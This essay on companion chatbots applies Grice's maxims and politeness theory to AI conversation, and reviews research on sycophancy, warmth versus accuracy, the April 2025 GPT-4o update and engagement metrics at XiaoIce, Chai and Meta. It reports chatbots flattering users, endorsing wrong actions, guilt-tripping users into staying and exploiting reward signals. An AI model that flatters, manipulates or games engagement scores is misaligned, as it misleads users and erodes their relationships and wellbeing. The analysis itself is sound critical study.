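Whether the greeting "I missed you" breaks Grice's maxim of quality depends partly on which half of the maxim one applies. The ban on saying what one believes to be false is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it is unclear whether it believes anything. *Language Models in Dialogue* raises this difficulty about honesty in general. The ban on saying things without adequate evidence is easier to apply, and the greeting, taken literally, breaks it, since an outsider can check whether there is any evidence.

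Many users would reply that they don't take the chatbot's messages literally. Voinea and colleagues defend this view with a theory of fiction by the philosopher Kendall Walton. A cup can serve as a stethoscope in a children's game, and the text of a novel similarly directs readers to imagine people who don't exist. The chatbot's messages do the same, except that the user helps to write the story. Ayrin said that she didn't believe Leo was real but that his effects on her life were. Another woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels. Manoli and colleagues also found that heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities.

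On this account, "I missed you" is no more a lie than an actor's line in a play. Grice's distinction between openly flouting a maxim and quietly violating it suggests when this defence works. The pretence is open only if the user knows about it, so the convention has to be part of the common ground. Otherwise, the chatbot is giving the user false information.

Even an open pretence suspends the maxim only for what belongs to the story. If a user plays a ship's captain and the chatbot plays the surgeon, the surgeon may claim to have trained in Naples. He should not say the next day that he trained in Venice, because the story has its own facts. And if the captain asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her real blood-pressure tablets, the answer has to be true in the real world. The boundary is harder to see in companion talk, because users bring so much of their own lives into it. Ayrin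 told Leo facts about her life and her psychology, so a remark from Leo about her could be part of the romance or a claim about the real Ayrin.

Two users can receive the same greeting and understand it differently. One treats her companion like a romance novel, so the greeting doesn't deceive her. The other began the same way but now takes the greeting as fact, and she turns down weekends with friends because she thinks the chatbot will be lonely. Character.AI tells users, in a notice where they type, that everything its characters say is made up, and some laws require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Such notices may help, but users who see them every day can stop noticing them.

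A more useful safeguard is for the chatbot to step out of the story and say no when the second woman asks whether it was really lonely. The first woman might ask the same question in play and be annoyed by the answer, but a spoiled scene matters much less than another cancelled weekend.

Users who know that a chatbot's talk is fiction can still be affected by it. Voinea and colleagues point out that people feel real fear at a horror film without believing they are in danger. They also discuss users who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II after his AI companion encouraged him. Such cases can't show how often chatbots cause harm, or whether these users still understood that the conversations were fiction. Voinea and colleagues nevertheless hold companies morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, because companies can monitor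 use, change a chatbot after release and design it in ways that blur fiction and reality. It is fair to answer the charge that a chatbot lies by saying that its talk is fiction, but a plea such as "Don't go, I'll be so sad" can still put pressure on a user who knows the chatbot feels no sadness.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would allow a therapy chatbot to say "I'm sorry to hear that" if it improves the patient's wellbeing and the nature of the interaction is transparent. That phrase is easy to justify because people say it to strangers out of courtesy. "I missed you" claims an attachment, so it needs stronger evidence that it benefits the user. "Welcome back, how did the interview go?" is also warm but makes no claim about the chatbot's feelings.

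### Does a cooperative chatbot do its user any good?

Some linguists would object that this expects too much of Grice's theory. Davies (2000), in *Grice's Cooperative Principle*, argues that readers have confused his technical term with the everyday meaning of cooperation, a mistake she calls "cooperation drift". Grice wanted to explain how listeners work out what speakers mean, and a speaker can rely on that process while being unpleasant. In one of her examples, a lecturer at a party asks a new colleague, a poet, what sort of poetry he writes, and he aggressively tells her to name six poets. His reply flouts the maxim of relation, and she understands that he thinks she knows nothing about poetry. If an exchange this hostile fits Grice's theory, then fitting the theory doesn't make a conversation good.

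Grice wanted to show that following the maxims is reasonable, not just describe how people talk. He argued that anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, such as learning things or influencing others, has an interest in talk that generally follows them. He wasn't certain he could prove this, but the argument is plausible and supports using the maxims as advice. For example, a user who wants to understand her tenancy agreement has good reason to want a chatbot that is truthful, relevant and clear.

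The advice depends on the goal, however, and the maxims provide no way to judge the goal. A chatbot could follow all four while helping a user write messages that cut off her last two friends. *Language Models in Dialogue* therefore adds two maxims for conversations with AI, benevolence and transparency. Benevolence covers avoiding harm and refusing to support harmful requests, and transparency includes admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Grice recognised moral and social maxims, such as politeness, but kept them separate from his four. A developer who wants a chatbot to be good for its users has to set that goal separately, and can then use the maxims to help achieve it.

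### Scoring the norms

Researchers have begun to turn the maxims into scores. *Amulet* (2025) gives model graders a checklist for choosing between two possible replies to the last message in a conversation. The checklist splits quantity into two criteria, enough information and no unnecessary detail, and also includes benevolence and transparency. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) had a small language model judge whether replies to questions from Reddit followed each of Grice's maxims and whether they showed signs of human-likeness, such as claimed emotions. Two people checked 150 of the model's judgements on each point.

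| What the grader judged | First person agreed | Second person agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% |
| Manner | 71% | 84% |
| Relation | 51% | 73% |
| Claimed emotions | 98% | 98% |
| Claimed personal relationships | 99% | 99% |

The high figure for quality doesn't show that the replies were true. Pawar and colleagues defined quality as whether a reply seems genuine and reliable, and they warn that their scores don't measure factual accuracy, so a confident falsehood could still be rated highly. To score truthfulness, an evaluator has to check claims about the world against evidence and the chatbot's claims about itself against how it works.

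Relation, the maxim of relevance, was the hardest to grade, although it mattered most to Alexa's users. Grice also found relevance difficult, partly because people change the subject for good reasons, as friends often do. A stronger grader would probably do better than the small model in this study, but it would still have to determine whether a change of subject was welcome.

Claims of emotion and relationship look much easier to detect, though the near-perfect figures call for some caution. Such claims were rare in the replies, so a grader that always answered "absent" would usually have been right. The two people also saw the grader's answer before judging it, which may have inclined them to agree. Developers of companion chatbots should test the grader on conversations that contain many such claims.

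Yes-or-no scores also lose information because, as Davies points out, people can follow a principle to a greater or lesser degree. A reply with one unnecessary sentence and a reply with thirty both fail a strict test of quantity, but users will mind the second much more.

An evaluator could test Sterken and Kirkpatrick's requirements for memory directly. She could mention a sister's name in one conversation, correct it in the next and see which name the chatbot uses a week later. She could also count how often it brings up old subjects where they don't belong. It is similarly straightforward to test whether the chatbot drops a role when a user sincerely asks if its feelings are real. It is harder to score whether a particular user understands the convention behind "I missed you", because the user may write the same affectionate replies either way, so an evaluator would have to ask.

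## Politeness, warmth and agreement

According to Grice's maxims, speakers should be brief and clear, but people with something unwelcome to say are often neither. A man who finds his friend's speech too long might praise the opening, apologise for being fussy and wonder aloud whether the ending could be shorter. The padding contains almost no information about the speech, but the friend can infer from it that the man still likes him. This social side of conversation matters a great deal to people who turn to a chatbot for company.

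### Face, and five ways to handle bad news

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson first published the best-known theory of politeness in 1978. They built on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image that a person wants others to accept. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Criticism threatens the listener's positive face and a demand threatens her negative face, so Brown and Levinson call both face-threatening acts. In their theory, politeness is what speakers do to reduce the threat.

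Imagine that a user shows her companion chatbot a speech for her sister's wedding, and it includes a joke about the sister's first husband that will upset people. The theory distinguishes five options:

- Say it baldly: "Cut the joke about her first husband."
- Use positive politeness, which expresses approval or fellow feeling: "The canoe story is lovely. I'd cut the joke about her first husband, though."
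- Use negative politeness, which stresses the listener's freedom: "It's your speech, and you know the family, but you might want to cut the joke about her first husband."
- Hint: "Will anyone from her first marriage be there?"
- Say nothing about the joke.

The bald version and the two polite ones contain the same advice. If the chatbot only hints, the user has to work out the advice herself and may miss it.

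Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers choose among these options by the weight of the threat, W = D + P + R. D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious their culture considers this kind of threat. The theory predicts more politeness as the weight increases. These quantities have no units, so the formula is only useful for ranking cases. P is awkward to apply to a companion chatbot. The user can cancel her subscription, which gives the developer a commercial reason to make the chatbot more deferential than a friend would be.

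Brown and Levinson meant their theory to apply to all cultures, but other linguists dispute that it does. In Japanese, for example, speakers have to choose verb forms that reflect their relationship to the listener, even when talking about the weather. Politeness of this kind is partly a social obligation and doesn't soften any particular threat. Thanking a close friend can seem normal in one country and cold in another. A chatbot with a single default manner will probably strike some users as blunt and others as evasive. There is little direct evidence about this, because the main experiments on warm and agreeable chatbots were in English and often recruited only Americans.

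### Four qualities that ratings run together

Politeness is easy to confuse with warmth, empathy and agreement. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions, and so to see it as trustworthy, friendly and sociable. Empathy means recognising what the user feels and responding to it. Agreement means endorsing what the user believes or has done. A person can be polite without being warm, or warm but rude. A chatbot can also be warm without relationship-seeking behaviour, since it can be kind without claiming to have feelings.

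The man who told a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother shows why the differences matter. Say that he had promised to drive their mother to a hospital appointment and forgot. His brother had to leave work to take her, and that evening called him useless in front of his children. The man hung up on his brother's next call, and he asks the chatbot whether he was right to. It could reply in any of these ways:

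- A cold correction: "No. You forgot the appointment and your brother had to deal with it. You should apologise."
- A warm agreement: "I'm so sorry, that must have really hurt. You have so much on your plate, and you don't owe him anything after that."
- A warm correction: "That must have been horrible, especially with the kids there, and he shouldn't have said it. But he did have to leave work because you forgot. I'd ring him and apologise for that part."

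The cold correction is unkind and also incomplete, because it is right about the appointment but leaves out the insult. The warm agreement leaves out the brother's afternoon and the mother's appointment. Only the warm correction covers what both brothers did. A rater scoring the replies for supportiveness might well prefer the warm agreement, and one checking only whether the chatbot noticed the man's fault would score the two corrections equally.

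Raters tend to see politeness, warmth and agreement together. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The sycophancy ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic. People tended to have favourable opinions of chatbots that seemed excited and unfavourable opinions of those that seemed obsequious, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed.

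The final scale has eight statements, one of which is that the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint. Raters can endorse this whether or not the viewpoint deserved support, so a chatbot can get a high score for agreeing with the user either way. This is hard to avoid in the conversations the researchers designed the scale for, which have no correct answer.

A reply can seem less warm when it agrees too much. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies to a personal conflict and a work conflict, written at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Perceived warmth rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then in most conditions fell for the sycophantic ones, presumably because people distrust someone who approves of everything.

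Automatic scores can also confuse these qualities. Ibrahim and colleagues used a measure of warmth that compares how likely a text would be from someone close, such as a friend, with how likely it would be from a stranger. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tested this measure on pairs of replies that people had rated for empathy. It picked the reply that people found more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, compared with 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a grader. The measure is clearly a poor one for empathy, but it may still be adequate for warm language, which it was designed to measure, and Ibrahim and colleagues confirmed with human raters that their warmer models seemed warmer.

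### What politeness is good for and what it can hide

There are good reasons for a companion chatbot to be polite. Someone who has just admitted to forgetting his mother's appointment will probably say more if the first reply doesn't scold him, and the chatbot needs the rest of the story to give sensible advice. Negative politeness also expresses respect, because it leaves the decision with the person who has to live with it. Polite criticism may also be more effective, since research cited in *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that people are more likely to take polite advice than harsh advice.

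Politeness becomes a problem when a developer treats it as the goal, because the surest way to avoid threatening someone's face is never to disagree. Cheng and colleagues define social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of the user's face. They compared the answers of eight models with people's answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice, using GPT-4o to detect four behaviours:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
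|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the user about her feelings | 76% | 22% |
| Hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope or reflect, not ways to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

The researchers tested a fifth behaviour, moral endorsement, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 42% of the cases where the forum had blamed the poster. When one poster had left his rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, GPT-4o took his side and praised his intention to clean up.

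These models are now old, and the human answers used for comparison came from strangers, who may be less kind than friends. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, also object that this kind of scoring counts acknowledging a user's feelings as sycophancy even when this is appropriate. If a user's father has just died, a chatbot that offers no comfort would get a better score than one that does. The figures for moral endorsement and accepted assumptions are therefore more worrying than the figure for reassurance.

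Hedging falls in between. "You might want to cut the joke" is clear to most English speakers. But if the chatbot praises the speech for three paragraphs and then mentions the joke among notes on punctuation, the user could reasonably conclude that the joke is fine.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Training can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody wants one. First, a rater reads a user's account of a quarrel and picks the better of two replies. She has a minute or two and has heard only one side. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters choose the reply that agrees with the user when the two are otherwise equally good.

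The developer then trains a reward model on these choices. With the usual formula, the model learns to score the agreeing reply about 0.41 points higher than the other reply (ln(0.6/0.4)), whether or not the user was right.

Next, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, training that balances the two aims perfectly multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the agreeing reply by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 60, so a chatbot that originally agreed half the time would now agree about 98% of the time. Real training seldom reaches this ideal, and the replies also differ in other ways that affect the score. But the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can produce a chatbot that agrees almost every time.

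Once the chatbot is public, users' thumbs-up ratings can also favour agreement. Users have an even stronger reason than paid raters to prefer it, since the replies are about them. Preference data appear to contain this bias. Cheng and colleagues found that the preference datasets developers use for training tended to favour socially sycophantic replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

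OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and included changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

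OpenAI did not give the weights, but invented numbers show how a small change in them can reverse which reply the training favors. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 3 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points lower overall (0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2). At 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher (0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = +0.2).

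Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. It relied on the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

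The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval and usage, and the new training signal had trained the model to win approval. A more flattering model would do better on such a test. The expert testers were useful because they judged the replies by something other than their own enjoyment.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and then restored the earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Its explanation is plausible and unusually frank, but it was an early assessment by the company responsible, and it included no data that outsiders could use to check how much each change contributed. (Withdrawing the update did not end users' attachment to GPT-4o, and many protested when OpenAI later removed the model itself.)

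### What agreement does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on whether a flattering chatbot is harmful or merely irritating, using conflicts much like the one between the brothers. The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

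In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half were randomly assigned a chatbot that endorsed their actions, and the other half one that didn't. Compared with the second group, those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 1.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and said they were more likely to use it again.

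Another experiment separated agreement from warmth. The 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement made people feel about 2.1 points more in the right and 1.3 points less willing to make amends. Tone had no significant effect on either measure.

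For the man and his brother, this suggests that the warm correction would do about as much as the cold one to prompt an apology. It also suggests that developers can't solve the problem by making an agreeable chatbot sound more neutral. Labelling the reply as AI doesn't seem to help either. In a third experiment, with 801 people, participants trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but the reply affected their judgement of the conflict just as much.

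The likely reason is that the agreeable replies less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or considered that person's point of view. Participants also wrote messages to the other person, and 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreeable ones.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right, and for them a greater willingness to apologise would not be an improvement. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone made up with the other person.

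### Does training for warmth reduce accuracy?

In the experiment on tone, researchers controlled what each reply said, but training a model to be warmer may also change the content of its replies. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on factual questions.

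All five models became less accurate. Error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models averaged 7.4 points, but grew to 11.9 points when the user said he was sad and 11 points when he stated a false belief along with the question. In the researchers' example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right.

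To check that warmth rather than the extra training was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models performed about as well as the originals or better. All five warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics, and four did so on tests of broad knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable.

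Shi and colleagues argue that much of the loss comes from a mismatch between the training data, which were long conversations, and the tests, which were mostly single questions, rather than from the warm tone. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and also trained models on the original replies with no change of tone, which Ibrahim and colleagues had not done. These models became less accurate too. On common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% whether its training replies were warm or unchanged. Qwen3-8B's fell from 82% to 76% with warm replies and to 73% with unchanged ones.

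The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their titles. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, of about eight billion parameters, and the one model that lost broad knowledge in the earlier study was that size too. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on larger models, where the extra training did little damage by itself. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any such training, and warmth itself may reduce accuracy in larger ones. Testing this would require training large models on the unchanged replies, which neither team did.

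A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth does more harm when a chatbot uses it for every subject than when it matches its tone to the subject. They built a smaller training set that resembled the test questions, and made one version that was warm throughout and another that varied the tone, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. With the uniformly warm version, accuracy on general knowledge and common misconceptions fell by three points at most. But on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm models scored 7 to 29 points lower than the models with matched tone. The size of the effect is uncertain because this test had only 125 items and the experiment had no version with unchanged tone.

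Matching tone to subject is harder in a companion chatbot. A frightened user may ask about a drug dose and describe her divorce in the same message, and she needs both accuracy and comfort in the reply.

### Can a chatbot be warm and candid?

The best evidence on current models comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who scored sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging what the user has shared without exaggerating it or taking over their decisions. In one of their examples, a team leader is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and believes he did it on purpose. A good reply acknowledges her frustration and says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. The chatbot should hold that position if she merely insists, but change it if she produces a message in which the colleague admits he missed the deadline deliberately. Refusing to change it at that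 point also counts as a failure.

The researchers used language models to write and refine 500 scenarios. Another model played the user, sending five messages and putting pressure on the chatbot when it disagreed. A model grader then scored the whole conversation. With ordinary instructions, the eight models tested failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the relevant scenarios, and nearly all the failures came after the first reply. Seven of the eight failed to acknowledge the user properly in at most 5.5% of the scenarios that tested this. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic model but failed on acknowledgement in 26%.

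Instructions to put accuracy first made the models much less sycophantic and also colder. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a third set of instructions, which asked for firm judgement and proportionate warmth together, and tried it on four models. The results for two of them show the pattern:

| Model and instructions | Sycophancy failures | Acknowledgement failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
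| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | under 2% |

Warmth and candour conflict somewhat in current models, but much less than the accuracy-first results suggest. The balanced instructions removed more than half of Gemini's sycophancy failures and over two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's, without making either model colder. The accuracy-first instructions still produced the least sycophancy in all four models, so some conflict remained.

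The researchers adjusted the balanced instructions by hand to do well on the study's scoring rules, which gave those instructions an advantage. The scenarios are also probably harder than everyday conversation, so the failure rates don't estimate how often chatbots flatter people in ordinary use. The language models produced two versions of each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models in the study, failed only one version, the researchers kept that one. The comparison between instructions is still informative, because every model faced the same scenarios. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have chosen the accuracy-first version of Gemini, and many users preoccupied with a quarrel would have received the cold correction.

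## Engagement as the measure of success

In the experiments on real quarrels, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot said they were more likely to use it again. A company can check whether users actually return, because its servers already record every message and visit. It can therefore measure engagement for all its users without asking them anything. Many companies treat rising engagement as a sign that a chatbot is improving, and some developers have argued that engagement is the right definition of success for a social chatbot.

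### Five measures and a sleepless user

Developers at Microsoft and at Chai, a companion app, have published definitions of the most common measures.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation-turns per session (CPS) | turns / sessions | Sessions of 4, 6 and 20 turns: 30/3 = 10 |
| Mean conversation length | user messages / conversations | The same three sessions: 10 |
| Retry rate | replies the user asked the chatbot to redo / all replies | 3 of 30 replies: 10% |
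| Star rating | rated replies with at least S stars / all rated replies | 8 of 10 rated replies got four stars: 80% |
| Day-30 retention | new users who chat on day 30 / all new users | 80 of 1,000 users: 8% |

A turn is one message from the user plus the chatbot's reply, so turns per session and mean conversation length are effectively the same measure. The retry rate and the star rating reflect what users think of single replies, so they are closer to engagingness than to engagement. Retention is often what a company most wants to raise, but it takes a month to measure, and test users must keep the same chatbot throughout.

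A woman who can't sleep because she thinks she offended a colleague in an email might talk to a chatbot. One chatbot asks what she wrote and whether the colleague answered. She remembers that the colleague sent a cheerful thank-you an hour later, feels silly and says goodnight after four turns. Another asks how long she has felt like this, who else she might have upset and what she thinks will happen at work. After twenty turns with it, she is still awake and has two new worries.

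The second chatbot scores five times as high on turns per session. It may also have higher retention, since she will probably have another worry to bring to it tomorrow. But she could also reach twenty turns by calming down after four and then spending a happy half hour talking about her garden.

### XiaoIce and the case for long conversations

*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) gives the clearest statement of the engagement view. It proposes conversation-turns per session (CPS) as the success metric for social chatbots. The paper comes from the makers of XiaoIce, the Microsoft chatbot that came last on Meena's two-question score. It argues that a search engine should need one turn, a personal assistant one to three, and a system that books travel or handles customer service three to seven. A social chatbot should reach ten or more, according to the paper, because it exists to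 meet needs for affection and belonging, which requires rather long conversations.

In one example, a user asks XiaoIce the time. XiaoIce knows the answer but first says something else to learn more about what the user wants and steer the chat toward a more interesting topic. It gives the time only at the end, then asks whether the user is planning a trip. By Grice's maxims, this is a poor answer to a simple question, but it leads to a higher CPS than a good answer would.

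Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, refined the metric by averaging CPS over millions of users and a long period, typically one to six months. The average rose from 5 turns for the first version in 2014 to 23 for the fourth in 2016, and was still 23 in 2018. They compared this with 14.6 for the socialbots in Amazon's contest and 9 for conversations between people in their own user study.

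The comparison with people is a reason to doubt CPS as a measure of success, since it would imply that XiaoIce was more than twice as good at conversation as a person. A likelier explanation for XiaoIce's higher CPS is that people have other things to do and must eventually end a conversation, while a chatbot never has to.

### Do long averages defeat cheap tricks?

Zhou and colleagues foresaw that a chatbot could inflate its CPS with bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which can extend a conversation because the user has to explain. They argued that few users would return to such a chatbot, so its CPS would fall in the long run. A useful skill, such as quickly switching off the lights, shortens the current session, but the user learns to rely on the chatbot and talks to it more over the following months.

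This argument is reasonable as a claim about how many people will keep using the chatbot, but CPS (conversation turns per session) doesn't measure that. Suppose 100 people each have one session a day. Eighty chat for 5 turns and twenty for 30, so the average is 10. The developer then adds an irritating trick, and sixty of the people with short sessions leave. The average rises to 17.5, even though nobody else changes their behaviour. Averaging over six months doesn't solve the problem, because people have no sessions to count after they leave.

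Zhou and colleagues also tracked the number of users, which would reveal the loss. However, they describe "active users" as subscribed users, and someone who stopped chatting months ago may still be subscribed. Day-30 retention would be a better check.

Between XiaoIce's fourth and sixth versions, CPS stayed at 23 while Microsoft added many task skills and the number of users grew from 150 million to 660 million. This is consistent with the claim that useful skills do no lasting harm to CPS, but it doesn't prove it, because Microsoft also added voice conversation and launched XiaoIce in new countries during those years, and either could have changed the average.

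Averaging engagement over a long period works best against tricks that annoy people, but it doesn't protect against a design that keeps them talking for months because they are lonely or find it hard to stop. XiaoIce's longest recorded conversation lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. Its developers limited each session to 30 minutes for the sake of users' health, which meant overriding their own success metric.

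### How Chai trained a chatbot to keep people talking

XiaoIce's makers used engagement to judge their chatbot. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai also used it to choose its chatbot's replies. Chai started with GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made its replies dull.

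Next they needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies, which they labelled using users' behaviour instead of paying people to do it. In each recorded conversation, they labelled the last K replies 0 and all the earlier ones 1, assuming that the final replies had made the user lose interest. Setting K to 2 worked best.

The sleepless woman's case shows how this labeling can go wrong. In her four-turn conversation, the last two replies get a 0, including the one that settled her worry. In the twenty-turn conversation, eighteen replies get a 1. The final replies get a 0 whether the user stopped typing because she was satisfied, because she was bored, or because she had reached her bus stop.

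The developers then trained a reward model, a much smaller language model, on millions of these labelled replies. Given a conversation so far and a possible next reply, it estimated the probability that the reply deserved a 1. They left the chatbot itself unchanged and used the reward model for best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot writes N possible replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In most tests N was 4. Raising it to 16 made conversations about 14% longer still, but the computation required doubles each time N does.

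Finally, Chai ran A/B tests of the chatbot with and without the reward model. The shorter tests measured conversation length over about twelve hours. To measure retention, Chai followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

Irvine and colleagues report conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher. Their summary presents the second result as a consequence of the first, but the two figures come from different tests. The retention test compared three reward models, which had learned to predict different things:

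| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace barely changed how long they talked, but it apparently led more of them to return. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the last two are too close to rank with confidence. These results are good evidence against treating turns and return visits as interchangeable, and they come from a company that wanted to increase both.

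The retention figures are relative changes. If 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% increase raises that to about 13%, and the vast majority still leave.

### What the averages leave out

Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to what the chatbot says. When Chai added one second of delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter, and two seconds made them 6% shorter. Chai limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, and its data show a spike in conversations of exactly that length.

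A bigger problem is that a few very long conversations can distort the average length. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1% had more than 5,000. Those alone would add at least five messages to the average. When lengths vary this much, the average can remain unstable no matter how much data a company collects, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages.

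Leaving out the longest conversations makes the average steadier, but it excludes the heaviest users, whose lives the chatbot is most likely to affect for better or worse. A chatbot that extends a conversation past the cutoff, from 90 messages to 110, also removes it from the average and may lower its own score.

Researchers can also use the same counts to study whether a chatbot helps people. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) measured use of Ash, a mental health chatbot, in active days, sessions, messages and minutes, capping each session at 120 minutes in case someone had left the app open. It then tested whether people who used Ash more had better life satisfaction, relationships and sleep after four weeks, allowing for where each person had started. The study treated engagement as something like the dose of a medicine, which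 is worth increasing only if the patient gets better.

### Meta's engagement targets

The engagement view is still influential. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta developed the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and state that the goal was to improve engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the test, such as days, on which the average user was active. Depth is the total amount of use divided by the number of people who used the characters at all:

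Breadth = average over all users of (active periods / all periods)

Depth = total use / number of users with any use

If one user is active every day of a week and another is never active, breadth is 50%, and depth depends only on the first user. Depth, like CPS, can therefore rise when occasional users leave, but breadth would then fall. Reporting both breadth and depth is better than reporting CPS alone.

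Meta's main reward signal came from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. The developers also trained models to predict users' behaviour. They used two of these to select training examples, one predicting whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and the other whether the user would give a thumbs-up. They tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

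The eighth, version 12, failed. The reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. With real users, however, engagement breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to use far more emojis. Training had produced replies that scored well without engaging people, another example of Goodhart's law. Meta then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

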